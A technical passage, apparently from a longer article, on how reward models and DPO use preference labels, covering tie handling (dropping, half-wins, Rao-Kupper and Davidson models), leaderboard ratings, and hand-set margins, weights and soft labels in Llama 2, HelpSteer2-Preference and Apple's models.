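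In Du's study, one of the few to directly time annotators comparing AI responses, a binary choice took an average of 45.2 seconds and a grade on the five-point scale took 52.8 seconds, or 17% longer. For two equal responses, a label from five equally likely categories would carry 28% more information than a binary choice, so grading would still yield about 10% more information per hour. At a gap of 2, the six-grade scale would have a much larger advantage, about 130%.

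The 17% figure is doubtful, though. A third group used Du's own method, which required two sliders for each response, and took only 38.1 seconds. Setting four sliders is unlikely to be faster than choosing A or B, so the differences in time may be due more to the people in each group than to the formats.

Annotators spend most of each comparison reading. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed workers who judged which of two web documents was more relevant to a search. Choosing took 1.79 of 34.17 seconds without a tie option and 2.07 of 32.43 seconds with one. If an annotator spends ten minutes on a comparison, as WebGPT's annotators did, even 8 extra seconds to choose a grade would add just over 1% to the total time.

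Graded scales can take more effort as well as more time. Users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found simpler comparisons of robot behaviour slightly but consistently easier than a graded scale. Developers may also need to train annotators to use the grades in the same way, and the timings don't include that training.

The money could instead be spent on more annotators. For ratings of speech, Broukhim and colleagues estimate that good reliability costs nine times as much as a single rating. For two equal responses, a second forced choice doubles the information but also roughly doubles the cost, because another person has to read everything. A grade adds less information but takes only seconds. Extra annotators can also show that people disagree about which response is better, which a single annotator's grade cannot.

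## How are ties used in training and ranking models?

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses. Fifty choose Response 1, 20 choose Response 2 and 30 declare a tie. The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability, so a developer has to decide how to handle the 30 ties. OpenAI dropped ties for InstructGPT, and NVIDIA dropped pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie in HelpSteer2-Preference. For WebGPT, OpenAI counted a tie as half a win for each side. A developer can also switch to a model in which a tie is a third outcome with its own probability.

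The reward gap depends on whether ties are dropped or counted as half-wins. If they are dropped, Response 1 wins 50 of 70 comparisons, or 71%, which implies a gap of 0.92. If each tie counts as half a win for each response, Response 1 has 65 wins out of 100, which implies a gap of 0.62.

### Dropping ties

A developer who drops ties in effect assumes that the 30 undecided annotators would have split like the other 70, about 21 to 9. If they saw no difference, this overestimates the preference for Response 1.

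Dropping ties also discards evidence that a gap is small. A tie barely helps distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.1, but it is strong evidence against a large gap. In the noisy-difference model, with thresholds that make equal responses tie a third of the time, a tie is more than 30 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 5. The loss matters most when a pair has only one label. If that label is a tie, dropping it removes the pair from the training data, and the two scores depend entirely on what the model learned from other pairs.

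In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how a model trained without ties scores tied pairs. They had a language model translate a set of Chinese sentences 32 times each and scored the translations with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then trained the model with DPO on the clear pairs alone and computed its reward gaps on new pairs. The gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13.2. A gap of 13 means near-certainty, so the model often had an extreme preference between two translations of almost equal quality.

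### Counting a tie as half a win

A half-win is a soft label of 0.5, so the loss for a tied pair is

loss = −½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap).

The loss for a tie is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 0, and it rises in both directions. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive its slope in *Selective Tie Learning* as ½ tanh(gap/2). A tie therefore has no effect on scores that are already equal. At a gap of 2, it pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.38, and the strength is never more than 0.5 at any gap. A win for the better response at a gap of 2 pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.12, so one tie cancels about three wins at that gap.

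Developers can handle ties with existing software by entering each tied pair twice, once with each response as the winner, or by choosing the winner at random. The random choice has the same effect on average but adds noise.

Counting a tie as half a win for each response assumes that undecided annotators would split evenly if they had to choose. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) makes the same assumption about datasets without a tie option. On that view, the random guesses in a forced-choice dataset already act as half-wins, though nobody can identify them afterwards. But if undecided annotators tend to guess in favour of longer responses, forcing them to choose adds a length bias that half-wins would avoid.

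### Giving ties their own probability

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967, and Davidson published another extension in 1970. Both extensions use the positive strengths p₁ and p₂, where p = e^r and r is the reward, and add one parameter that controls how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper's version is the noisy-difference model with thresholds at −ln θ and ln θ, where θ is the added parameter. Their formulas are

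P(Response 1 wins) = p₁ / (p₁ + θp₂)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)p₁p₂ / [(p₁ + θp₂)(p₂ + θp₁)].

With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

Davidson started from the ratio of wins to losses, which he wanted to equal p₁/p₂ whether or not ties were possible. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

P(Response 1 wins) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + ν√(p₁p₂))

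P(tie) = ν√(p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ + ν√(p₁p₂)).

(Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν, so their parameter is half as large for the same probabilities.)

For two equal responses, p₁ = p₂ = 1. With θ = 2, Rao and Kupper's formula gives each response a 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 chance of winning, which leaves 1/3 for a tie. With ν = 1, Davidson's formula also gives each outcome a 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3 chance. With these values, the two formulas match for equal responses but diverge as the gap between the responses grows.

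| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 51% / 31% / 19% |
| 2 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 67% / 24% / 9% |
| 4 | 96% / 3% / 1% | 87% / 12% / 2% |

At a reward gap of 2, p₁ is e² (about 7.4) times p₂. Davidson's model keeps the stronger response's wins and losses in exactly that ratio. In Rao and Kupper's model the ratio rises to 12.4, because the threshold turns about 47% of the weaker response's wins into ties, but only 11% of the stronger response's. Ties also become rare faster in their model as the gap grows. When the gap is large, each extra point of reward divides the chance of a tie by about e (2.7), compared with about √e (1.6) in Davidson's.

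These differences determine what goes wrong when a developer uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry model instead. The table shows the gap the ordinary model would learn from many labels on a pair with a true gap of 2.

| Treatment of ties | Ties follow Rao-Kupper | Ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Count each as half a win | 1.83 | 1.31 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties does not bias the estimated gap between two responses, but it can lose information. With known parameters and a gap of 2, it loses about a quarter of the information under Davidson's model and more than half under Rao and Kupper's. When the two responses are equal, it loses none under either model.

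Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the half-win error for the Rao-Kupper case:

learned gap = true gap + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−true gap)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−true gap))].

The added term always moves the gap towards zero, by at most ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)]. This limit is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5, where equal responses tie two thirds of the time. Uniform shrinkage would do little harm, since the same response would still have the highest score. Shrinkage is more serious when annotators declare ties more readily on some kinds of prompt than on others, because the learned gaps then shrink by different amounts.

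Both models use a single tie parameter for all annotators and assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the gap in quality between the two responses. These assumptions fail when annotators declare ties at different rates, as Dana and Eli do, or when a tie means "cannot tell", which can happen even when one response is much better.

The losses also differ in how strongly they pull together the scores of a tied pair. When the reward model scores the two responses 2 points apart, the gradient has size 0.72 under the Rao-Kupper loss, 0.38 with half-wins and 0.29 under Davidson's loss. A mistaken tie therefore distorts the scores most under the Rao-Kupper loss.

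### Experiments with tie-aware training

Chen and colleagues incorporated each model into DPO separately and compared the two resulting versions with ordinary DPO. They trained all three on the clear and tied translation pairs together, and also trained ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone. For ordinary DPO, they labelled the translation with the slightly higher score in each tied pair as the winner, rather than counting the tie as half a win for each. The table gives the results of using the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new Chinese-English pairs as clear or tied.

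| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The Davidson version did about as well under its own formula, with 79.6% and 67.9%.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The two tie-aware versions avoided this loss and matched DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. In a later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

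These results support modelling ties rather than assigning them a winner, but they are less informative about ties declared by human annotators. From 32 translations, Chen and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and the pair with the closest scores, which leaves out the many pairs in between where an annotator would hesitate. They had no scores to define ties between summaries, so for each prompt they picked the pair that an earlier DPO model had scored most similarly.

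Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, used the Rao-Kupper model under another name, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. They took responses that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities, and treated equal scores as ties. In one tied pair, both responses to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois name ballet and score 8.5, but one adds a line claiming 95% confidence. A widely used binarised version of the data labels that response the winner, so a model trained on it could learn that stating a confidence level is good.

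Guo and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They tested them on 1,500 pairs with a clear winner and on the RewardBench collection. They report that their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on both, and did better in general tests of conversation and reasoning. But it also outperformed DPO on data without ties. Its loss for a clear winner requires a gap 0.5 larger than DPO's, and that change alone may explain part of the improvement.

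The data in the experiments by Liu, Ge and Zhu is closer to ordinary preference data, since it comes from Anthropic's helpful-harmless comparisons. The researchers had no ties from human annotators, which they call their main limitation, so they used two language models to find pairs of equally good responses. Llama 3 labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. The difference suggests that language models, like people, vary in how similar in quality two responses must be to count as a tie.

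They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of ties, once with DPO and once with the Rao-Kupper loss. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and its win rate was clearly above 50% when every training pair was a tie. That last result suggests that the DPO version got worse by learning arbitrary winners, but it gives little reason to think that the Rao-Kupper version learned anything from the ties. DPO training normally starts from the reference model, where all reward gaps are 0. At that point a tie produces no gradient under the Rao-Kupper loss, so training only on ties should leave the model unchanged.

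In a separate test, they assumed that the original forced choices contained hidden ties and corrected the gaps with the formula above. With θ = 5, a very small model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

### Both good or both bad

All of these losses depend only on the gap, so two excellent responses and two useless ones produce the same training signal. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) sorts ties into both-good and both-bad. A both-good label adds information about the level of quality, which the gap does not capture. A developer could use that label as a reason to make both responses more likely, whereas a plain tie is only a reason to treat them alike.

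The paper reports that small language models allowed to declare ties provide better training labels than large models or human experts who have to pick a winner. This suggests that a cheap labeller makes its worst errors on pairs it cannot tell apart, and that a tie option prevents many of those errors. It doesn't mean that small models are better judges, because the comparison changes both the labeller and the answer format.

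*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for generated videos with a Bradley-Terry loss extended to ties. On one benchmark, the model agreed with human labels in 72.2% of cases with ties included and 86.6% without them. The paper found that the loss kept widening the score gap on easy pairs, such as a real video against a synthetic one, which taught the model to rely on superficial clues. Limiting the gap on those pairs raised accuracy from 62.2% to 72.2%. The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, cover the data, the scoring layer and this limit but not the tie term, so they don't show how much it contributed.

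### Ties that teach a model what to ignore

Ties can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features, which clear winners cannot do. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies features, such as length, that accompany quality in the training data without being part of it. Ordinary training rewards these features because they help predict the winner. If two responses are equally good and only one is long, counting the tie as half a win for each pulls their scores together, and the model can do this only by giving less weight to length.

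*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes a test in which a small language model had to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, but irrelevant details such as the street number almost always pointed to the right hotel too. The researchers then tested the model on choices where that pattern continued, disappeared or reversed.

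| Training data | Pattern continues | Pattern disappears | Pattern reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winners only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus 30% ties with similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus 30% ties with very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the gain, even though the runs with ties had more of it. Both kinds of ties added the same number of pairs, but the ones with contrasting details helped much more. In a related test on a simple neural network, accuracy on reversed patterns stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs with clear winners. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

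Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse. Much of the difference comes from how the ties were labeled. The hotel experiment picked the winner of each tie at random, so the labels cancel out, while the translation ties were always labeled as wins for the response with the slightly higher score. According to the account of the hotel experiment, labels based on such small differences are risky because irrelevant features are most likely to sway a judge when two responses are nearly equal.

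Tie training needs pairs that really are equal in quality, which the researchers could ensure when they designed their hotels. If an annotator declares a tie because they can't check two conflicting dates, training on it would teach the model to ignore whether a date is correct. This risk matters more when developers select ties by reward gap. *Selective Tie Learning* shows that they can get a similar benefit from fewer ties by choosing those with the largest gap, since a tie the model already scores as equal changes nothing. That paper created its ties by altering a good response in ways that should not affect its quality. Among ties from annotators, the same rule would also select cases where the reward model correctly scored two responses differently and the annotator missed the difference.

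### Tied votes on leaderboards

Arena leaderboards mostly count a tie as half a win for each model. The Elo system gives each side half a point for a draw, and the Bradley-Terry calculation that Chatbot Arena's operators published counted both ties and "both are bad" votes as half-wins.

If the 100 labels from the start of this section were votes on two models, the rating difference would depend considerably on how ties are handled. On the usual scale, a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one.

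| Treatment of ties | Rating difference |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 108 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 120 points |
| Davidson, or ties dropped | 159 points |

Counting ties as half-wins also makes the rating difference depend on what visitors ask. If they cast another 100 votes on questions so easy that every vote is a tie, the difference falls from 108 points to 53, although neither model has changed. Dropping ties would leave it at 159. Tang and colleagues found that draws were more common on easy questions, which helps explain why ignoring draws slightly improved their predictions.

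The way ties are counted can also change the order of the models. Suppose model X wins 30 votes against a common opponent, ties 60 and loses 10, while model Y wins 62 and loses 38. If each tie counts as half a win, X scores 60% and Y scores 62%, so Y ranks higher. If ties are dropped, X scores 75% and ranks well above Y. Which order is more useful depends on whether the reader cares more about how often a model is better or how rarely it is worse.

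### Equally valid answers in RewardBench 2

Most tests of reward models only check whether the better response gets the higher score. RewardBench 2, a 2025 test collection, includes a set called Ties, in which each question has several correct answers and several wrong ones. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The test also checks whether the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers.

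For example, a question might ask for a colour of the rainbow. One reward model scores red at 3.1, blue at 2.9, green at 2.4 and the wrong answer, pink, at 0.5. Green scores 1.9 above pink, and the correct answers differ by at most 0.7, so this model passes both checks. Another model scores red at 6.0, blue at 3.0, green at 1.5 and pink at 1.0. It also ranks every correct answer above pink, but it scores red 4.5 points above green and green only 0.5 above pink. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it towards "red" far more strongly than away from "pink".

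Tie-aware training should help here, because it penalises large score gaps between equally good answers. Guo and colleagues could not have detected that benefit on the original RewardBench, because every comparison in it has a winner.

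## How do reward models use hand-set margins for "slightly" and "significantly" better?

Training on a tie pulls the two responses' scores together. Strength grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" can help determine how far apart the scores end up, but developers first have to turn the grades into numbers, which they have mostly chosen by hand. Meta subtracted these numbers from the reward gap for Llama 2, NVIDIA multiplied the loss by them for HelpSteer2-Preference, and Apple used them as soft labels for the models behind Apple Intelligence.

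### Three places to put the number

In the formulas below, the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(gap). In *Llama 2*, Meta subtracted a margin m inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(gap − m).

Meta tried two sets of margins. The large set was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The small set was a third as large, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, the model has to score the winner 3 points above the loser to get the same loss that equal scores would give without a margin.

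For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

loss = −m × log σ(gap),

with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They call this the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. It has much the same effect as showing the model each "much better" pair three times and each "slightly better" pair once.

Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Apple's version in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Each grade has its own soft label p for the annotator's choice:

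loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap).

Apple set p to 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better".

The gradient of each loss measures how strongly one label pushes the two scores apart. It is 1 − σ(gap) for an ordinary label, 1 − σ(gap − m) with a margin, m × (1 − σ(gap)) with a weight, and p − σ(gap) with a soft label. The table gives this gradient for a label with the strongest grade.

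| Current reward gap | No grade | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have similar effects. They differ most when the model is badly wrong or already right. When the model is badly wrong, a weight of 3 triples the push, whereas a margin barely changes it, because the push from a label with a margin can't exceed 1. But the margin keeps pushing long after the model has the order right, and at a gap of 3 it pushes about ten times as hard as an ordinary label.

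A soft label of 0.95 always pushes the two scores apart a little less than an ordinary label does. It stops pushing when the gap between the scores reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and pulls them back together beyond that. Apple's three weaker grades stop pushing at gaps of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Strong grades still have more influence than weak ones, since at a gap of 0 the four grades push with strengths of 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, from strongest to weakest.

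Wang and colleagues prefer weights to margins partly because of how the losses treat correct predictions. If annotators call a response "much better" and the model scores it 1 point above the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could move the model away from a prediction it already has right. The loss on this pair always pushes the preferred response's score further ahead, so it can't directly reverse the model's prediction for the pair. But widening this gap can also shift the scores of other pairs, which could make some of the model's correct predictions wrong.

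They also argue that annotators make fewer mistakes on "much better" pairs, so weighting gives more influence to the more reliable labels. Meta's results support this, since its reward models predicted strong grades far more accurately than weak ones. But when an annotator marks the wrong response as "much better", the mistake counts three times.

### Where the scores settle

Without soft labels, a single label never stops pushing, so the final gap depends on how often annotators disagree. Suppose 80 out of 100 annotators prefer Response 1, 20 prefer Response 2, and all of them choose "slightly better". The ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of ln(80/20), or 1.39. With a margin of 1 on every label, the pushes from the two groups balance when

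0.8 × σ(1 − gap) = 0.2 × σ(1 + gap),

which gives a gap of about 2.15. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means 90% of people prefer Response 1, although only 80% do.

A weight that is the same for every label leaves the gap at 1.39, because it multiplies both sides equally. Apple's soft label for "slightly better" shrinks the gap to 0.62, because it lowers the average target to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The annotators' split already reflects uncertainty about which response people prefer, and the soft label adds more.

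In practice, annotators give the same pair different grades. The next table assumes the noisy-difference model with six grades and thresholds at 0, ±1 and ±2. It shows the gap each loss would reach with a very large number of labels on one pair.

| True gap | No grade | Margins 1, 2, 3 | Weights 1, 2, 3 | Soft labels 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
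| 3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

All the losses keep these pairs in the right order, so the stretching does no harm if the developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to it because training usually balances the reward against a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Fully optimizing this objective multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap stretched to 2.7 multiplies them by about 15.

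Margins stretch small differences in quality proportionally more than large ones. In the table, they multiply a true gap of 1 by 2.7 and a true gap of 3 by 1.9. A developer could cancel a uniform stretch by raising β, but that can't fully cancel an uneven one.

*Llama 2* reports that adding the margin pushed the reward model's scores on test data towards two extremes, and that the large margins did so more than the small ones. Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which Meta used in later rounds, can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

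Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that σ(gap − m) is the probability that a noisy difference between the two responses is greater than m. This helps explain the stretching, because it means a margin loss treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". Without an upper limit, the label never counts as evidence that the responses are close. Models that learn thresholds from data add an upper limit.

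### A strong minority

The choice of loss can also decide which response scores higher, for example when 60 annotators find Response 1 slightly better and 40 find Response 2 much better.

| Loss | Final gap |
|---|---|
| No grade | 0.41 in favour of Response 1 |
| Margins 1 and 3 | 0.40 in favour of Response 1 |
| Weights 1 and 3 | 0.69 in favour of Response 2 |
| Soft labels 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.12 in favour of Response 2 |

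Weighting each comparison by its grade makes the vote 60 against 120, so the minority wins. The majority keeps its lead with margins, because a strong grade can't produce a gradient larger than 1, and weak grades produce gradients almost as large when the model ranks the responses in the wrong order.

Neither outcome is obviously correct. If the 40 annotators noticed a serious factual error that the others missed, Response 2 should win. But if they just dislike long answers and use strong grades freely, counting each of their votes three times distorts the result. Such pairs are common in some datasets, including MultiPref.

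### Half a point for Llama 2, no margin for Llama 3

Meta trained its helpfulness reward model without a margin and with each of the two sets, then compared accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
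| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

A margin that only widened the gap between the scores in every pair would not change accuracy, which depends on which response scores higher. The improvement must come from the model learning somewhat different things when strongly graded pairs have more influence on training. This fits the table, where "significantly better" pairs gained the most, up to 1.6 points. The large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs, which *Llama 2* describes as a drawback of larger margins.

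The average gain is half a point or less. Meta's 14 batches may have provided up to about 14,000 held-out comparisons. If two models disagreed on a tenth of them, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that margins help overall, and the 0.1-point difference between the two sets is too small to be meaningful.

Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. That would make sense if margins mainly make up for a shortage of labels, since the size of a difference can also be estimated from labels that record only the winner, given enough of them.

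A second change probably also made margins less useful. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model only on the top two grades, which had margins of 3 and 2 in the large set. At a gap of 0, those margins give training pushes of 0.95 and 0.88, so they hardly distinguish the two grades. Meta had already used most of the information in the grades to decide which pairs to keep.

The extreme scores are a less likely reason for the change. Meta used the Llama 3 reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses and then trained the chat model with DPO, so only the order of the scores mattered.

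### NVIDIA's comparison of the losses

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, using a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The margins were 1, 2 and 3, like Meta's large set. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

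Each version had two training runs. One started from the ordinary chat model, and the other started from a reward model already trained by regression to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Training with the ordinary loss lowered the score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it.

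The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points, which is some evidence in its favour, but the differences are small. If all comparisons counted equally, a difference of 1.2 points would be about 36 of the 2,985 comparisons. The improvement also varied by category. Starting from the chat model, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the ordinary loss on hard chat and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning. The margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 lower on reasoning.

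NVIDIA's choice of which scores to report adds more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss and saved a copy of each model every 10 training steps. They tested four copies on RewardBench, the three with the lowest validation loss and the last one, and reported the best score. Each figure in the table may therefore be the highest of about 12 scores, and chance may have raised the scores of some losses more than others.

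After learning that 42 of the roughly 10,000 prompts in their dataset overlapped with RewardBench prompts, the researchers removed those prompts and retrained the best scaled model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Some of the drop could be due to the overlap, but most of the 42 prompts probably shared only a template with the test prompts. Since removing so little data changed the score by 0.4 points, the scaled model's 0.7-point lead over the margin loss looks fragile.

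In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA later called RewardBench no longer relevant for evaluating the best recent reward models. In its maths questions, the correct and incorrect solutions format their final answers differently, so a reward model can pick the right one without checking the maths. GPT-4 chose the winners for some of the hard chat questions, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. The best models also score above 95%, which leaves little room to show improvement.

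These flaws matter less for comparing losses than for ranking models from different companies. NVIDIA's models learned from the same human labels, so none had an advantage from GPT-4's judgments in the training data. But the losses may still have led the models to weigh formatting differently. The scaled loss also gained the most over the ordinary loss in Hard chat, the category that relies partly on GPT-4's choices.

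Wang and colleagues tested the HelpSteer3-Preference reward models on two newer benchmarks, but kept the scaled loss because of the earlier comparison. That comparison does not rule out a better margin loss, because NVIDIA tried only one set of margins, and Meta's small set had done at least as well on average as its large one.

### Other tests of hand-set grades

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* states that soft labels worked better than the Llama 2 margin loss, but gives no figures. Apple's annotators also graded each response separately for instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Training the reward model to predict those grades as well improved its accuracy. Apple's 2025 report of the same title describes a similar combination of a preference loss and separate grades.

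Margins and soft labels can also work together. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examined the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, as estimated by reward models rather than graded by annotators. On these pairs, the training loss fell quickly while the validation loss rose, a sign that the model was memorising them. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining them with margins was particularly effective. This is plausible because a soft label gives the reward gap a finite target, which limits how far a margin can widen it.

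*ResponseRank* used the "slight" and "clear" ratings in MultiPref to rank pairs by strength, without assigning a number to either rating. Its reward model scored 0.6 percentage points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). *ResponseRank* attributes the small gain to noise in the ratings and to an uneven split between "slight" and "clear", which left fewer pairs to rank against each other.

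### Margins in DPO

The same losses work in DPO, where a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. A margin of 1 therefore requires the winner's probability relative to the loser's to grow by an extra factor of e^(1/β). This factor is e², or about 7.4, when β = 0.5, and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when β = 0.1.

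Wang and colleagues also trained chat models on HelpSteer2-Preference with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts judged by a language model, the ordinary version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2.7 points, so these results show no difference. On the two other tests, the scaled version scored highest on one and the margin version on the other.

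The margin may have made so little difference because Wang and colleagues set β to just 0.001 in the margin version. Even if training multiplied the winner's probability relative to the loser's by e¹⁰⁰, the reward gap would be only 0.1. With gaps so close to 0, pairs with margins of 1, 2 and 3 get almost constant training weights of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so a "much better" pair counts only 1.3 times as much as a "slightly better" one.

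Amini and colleagues add a margin to DPO and call the result ODPO, short for DPO with an offset. They set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' quality scores. In one experiment, people had rated summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7. A difference of one point gives an offset of 0, which is the same as ordinary DPO. Two points give 0.69, and six points give 1.79.

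GPT-4 then compared summaries from the two methods on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Only the 62% is clearly different from an even split, and one such result out of five is weak evidence that ODPO is better.

ODPO did better in two experiments that used automatic scores for positive sentiment and toxicity. When two scores differ by less than 1, the logarithm of the difference is negative, so the offset weakens the push. For a difference of 0.1, the offset is −2.3, and the push at a gap of 0 drops from 0.50 to 0.09. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from giving less weight to pairs of nearly equal responses. Llama 2's margins cannot do this because they are all zero or higher.

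Another test by Amini and colleagues fits this explanation. They used the plain difference in sentiment scores, which is always positive, as the offset. The model reached a similar level of positive sentiment, about 0.8, but its divergence from the starting model was about 1, compared with 0.4.

ODPO's advantage also shrank with more data in the toxicity experiment. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half, while ordinary DPO barely reduced it. At both sizes, ODPO produced all the models with the best trade-offs between low toxicity and closeness to the starting model. With 10,000 pairs, it produced 57% of them. Meta likewise found that margins helped its reward models less as data grew, although the datasets here were far smaller.

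### Soft labels in DPO

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use soft labels instead of offsets. Their method, MMPO, sets the target probability to σ(γ × difference in quality), where they tune γ on validation data. If γ were 0.5, a difference of 1 point would give a target of 62%, and a difference of 4 points would give 88%.

In one dataset, the quality scores were GPT-4's ratings of each response from 1 to 10. In the other, they were votes on replies to Reddit posts. Neither set of scores came from annotators' strength grades. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

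| Training | GPT-4 ratings | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

The advantage was much larger with Reddit votes, where ordinary DPO left the model worse than it started. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, so treating every small difference as a certain win does more harm.

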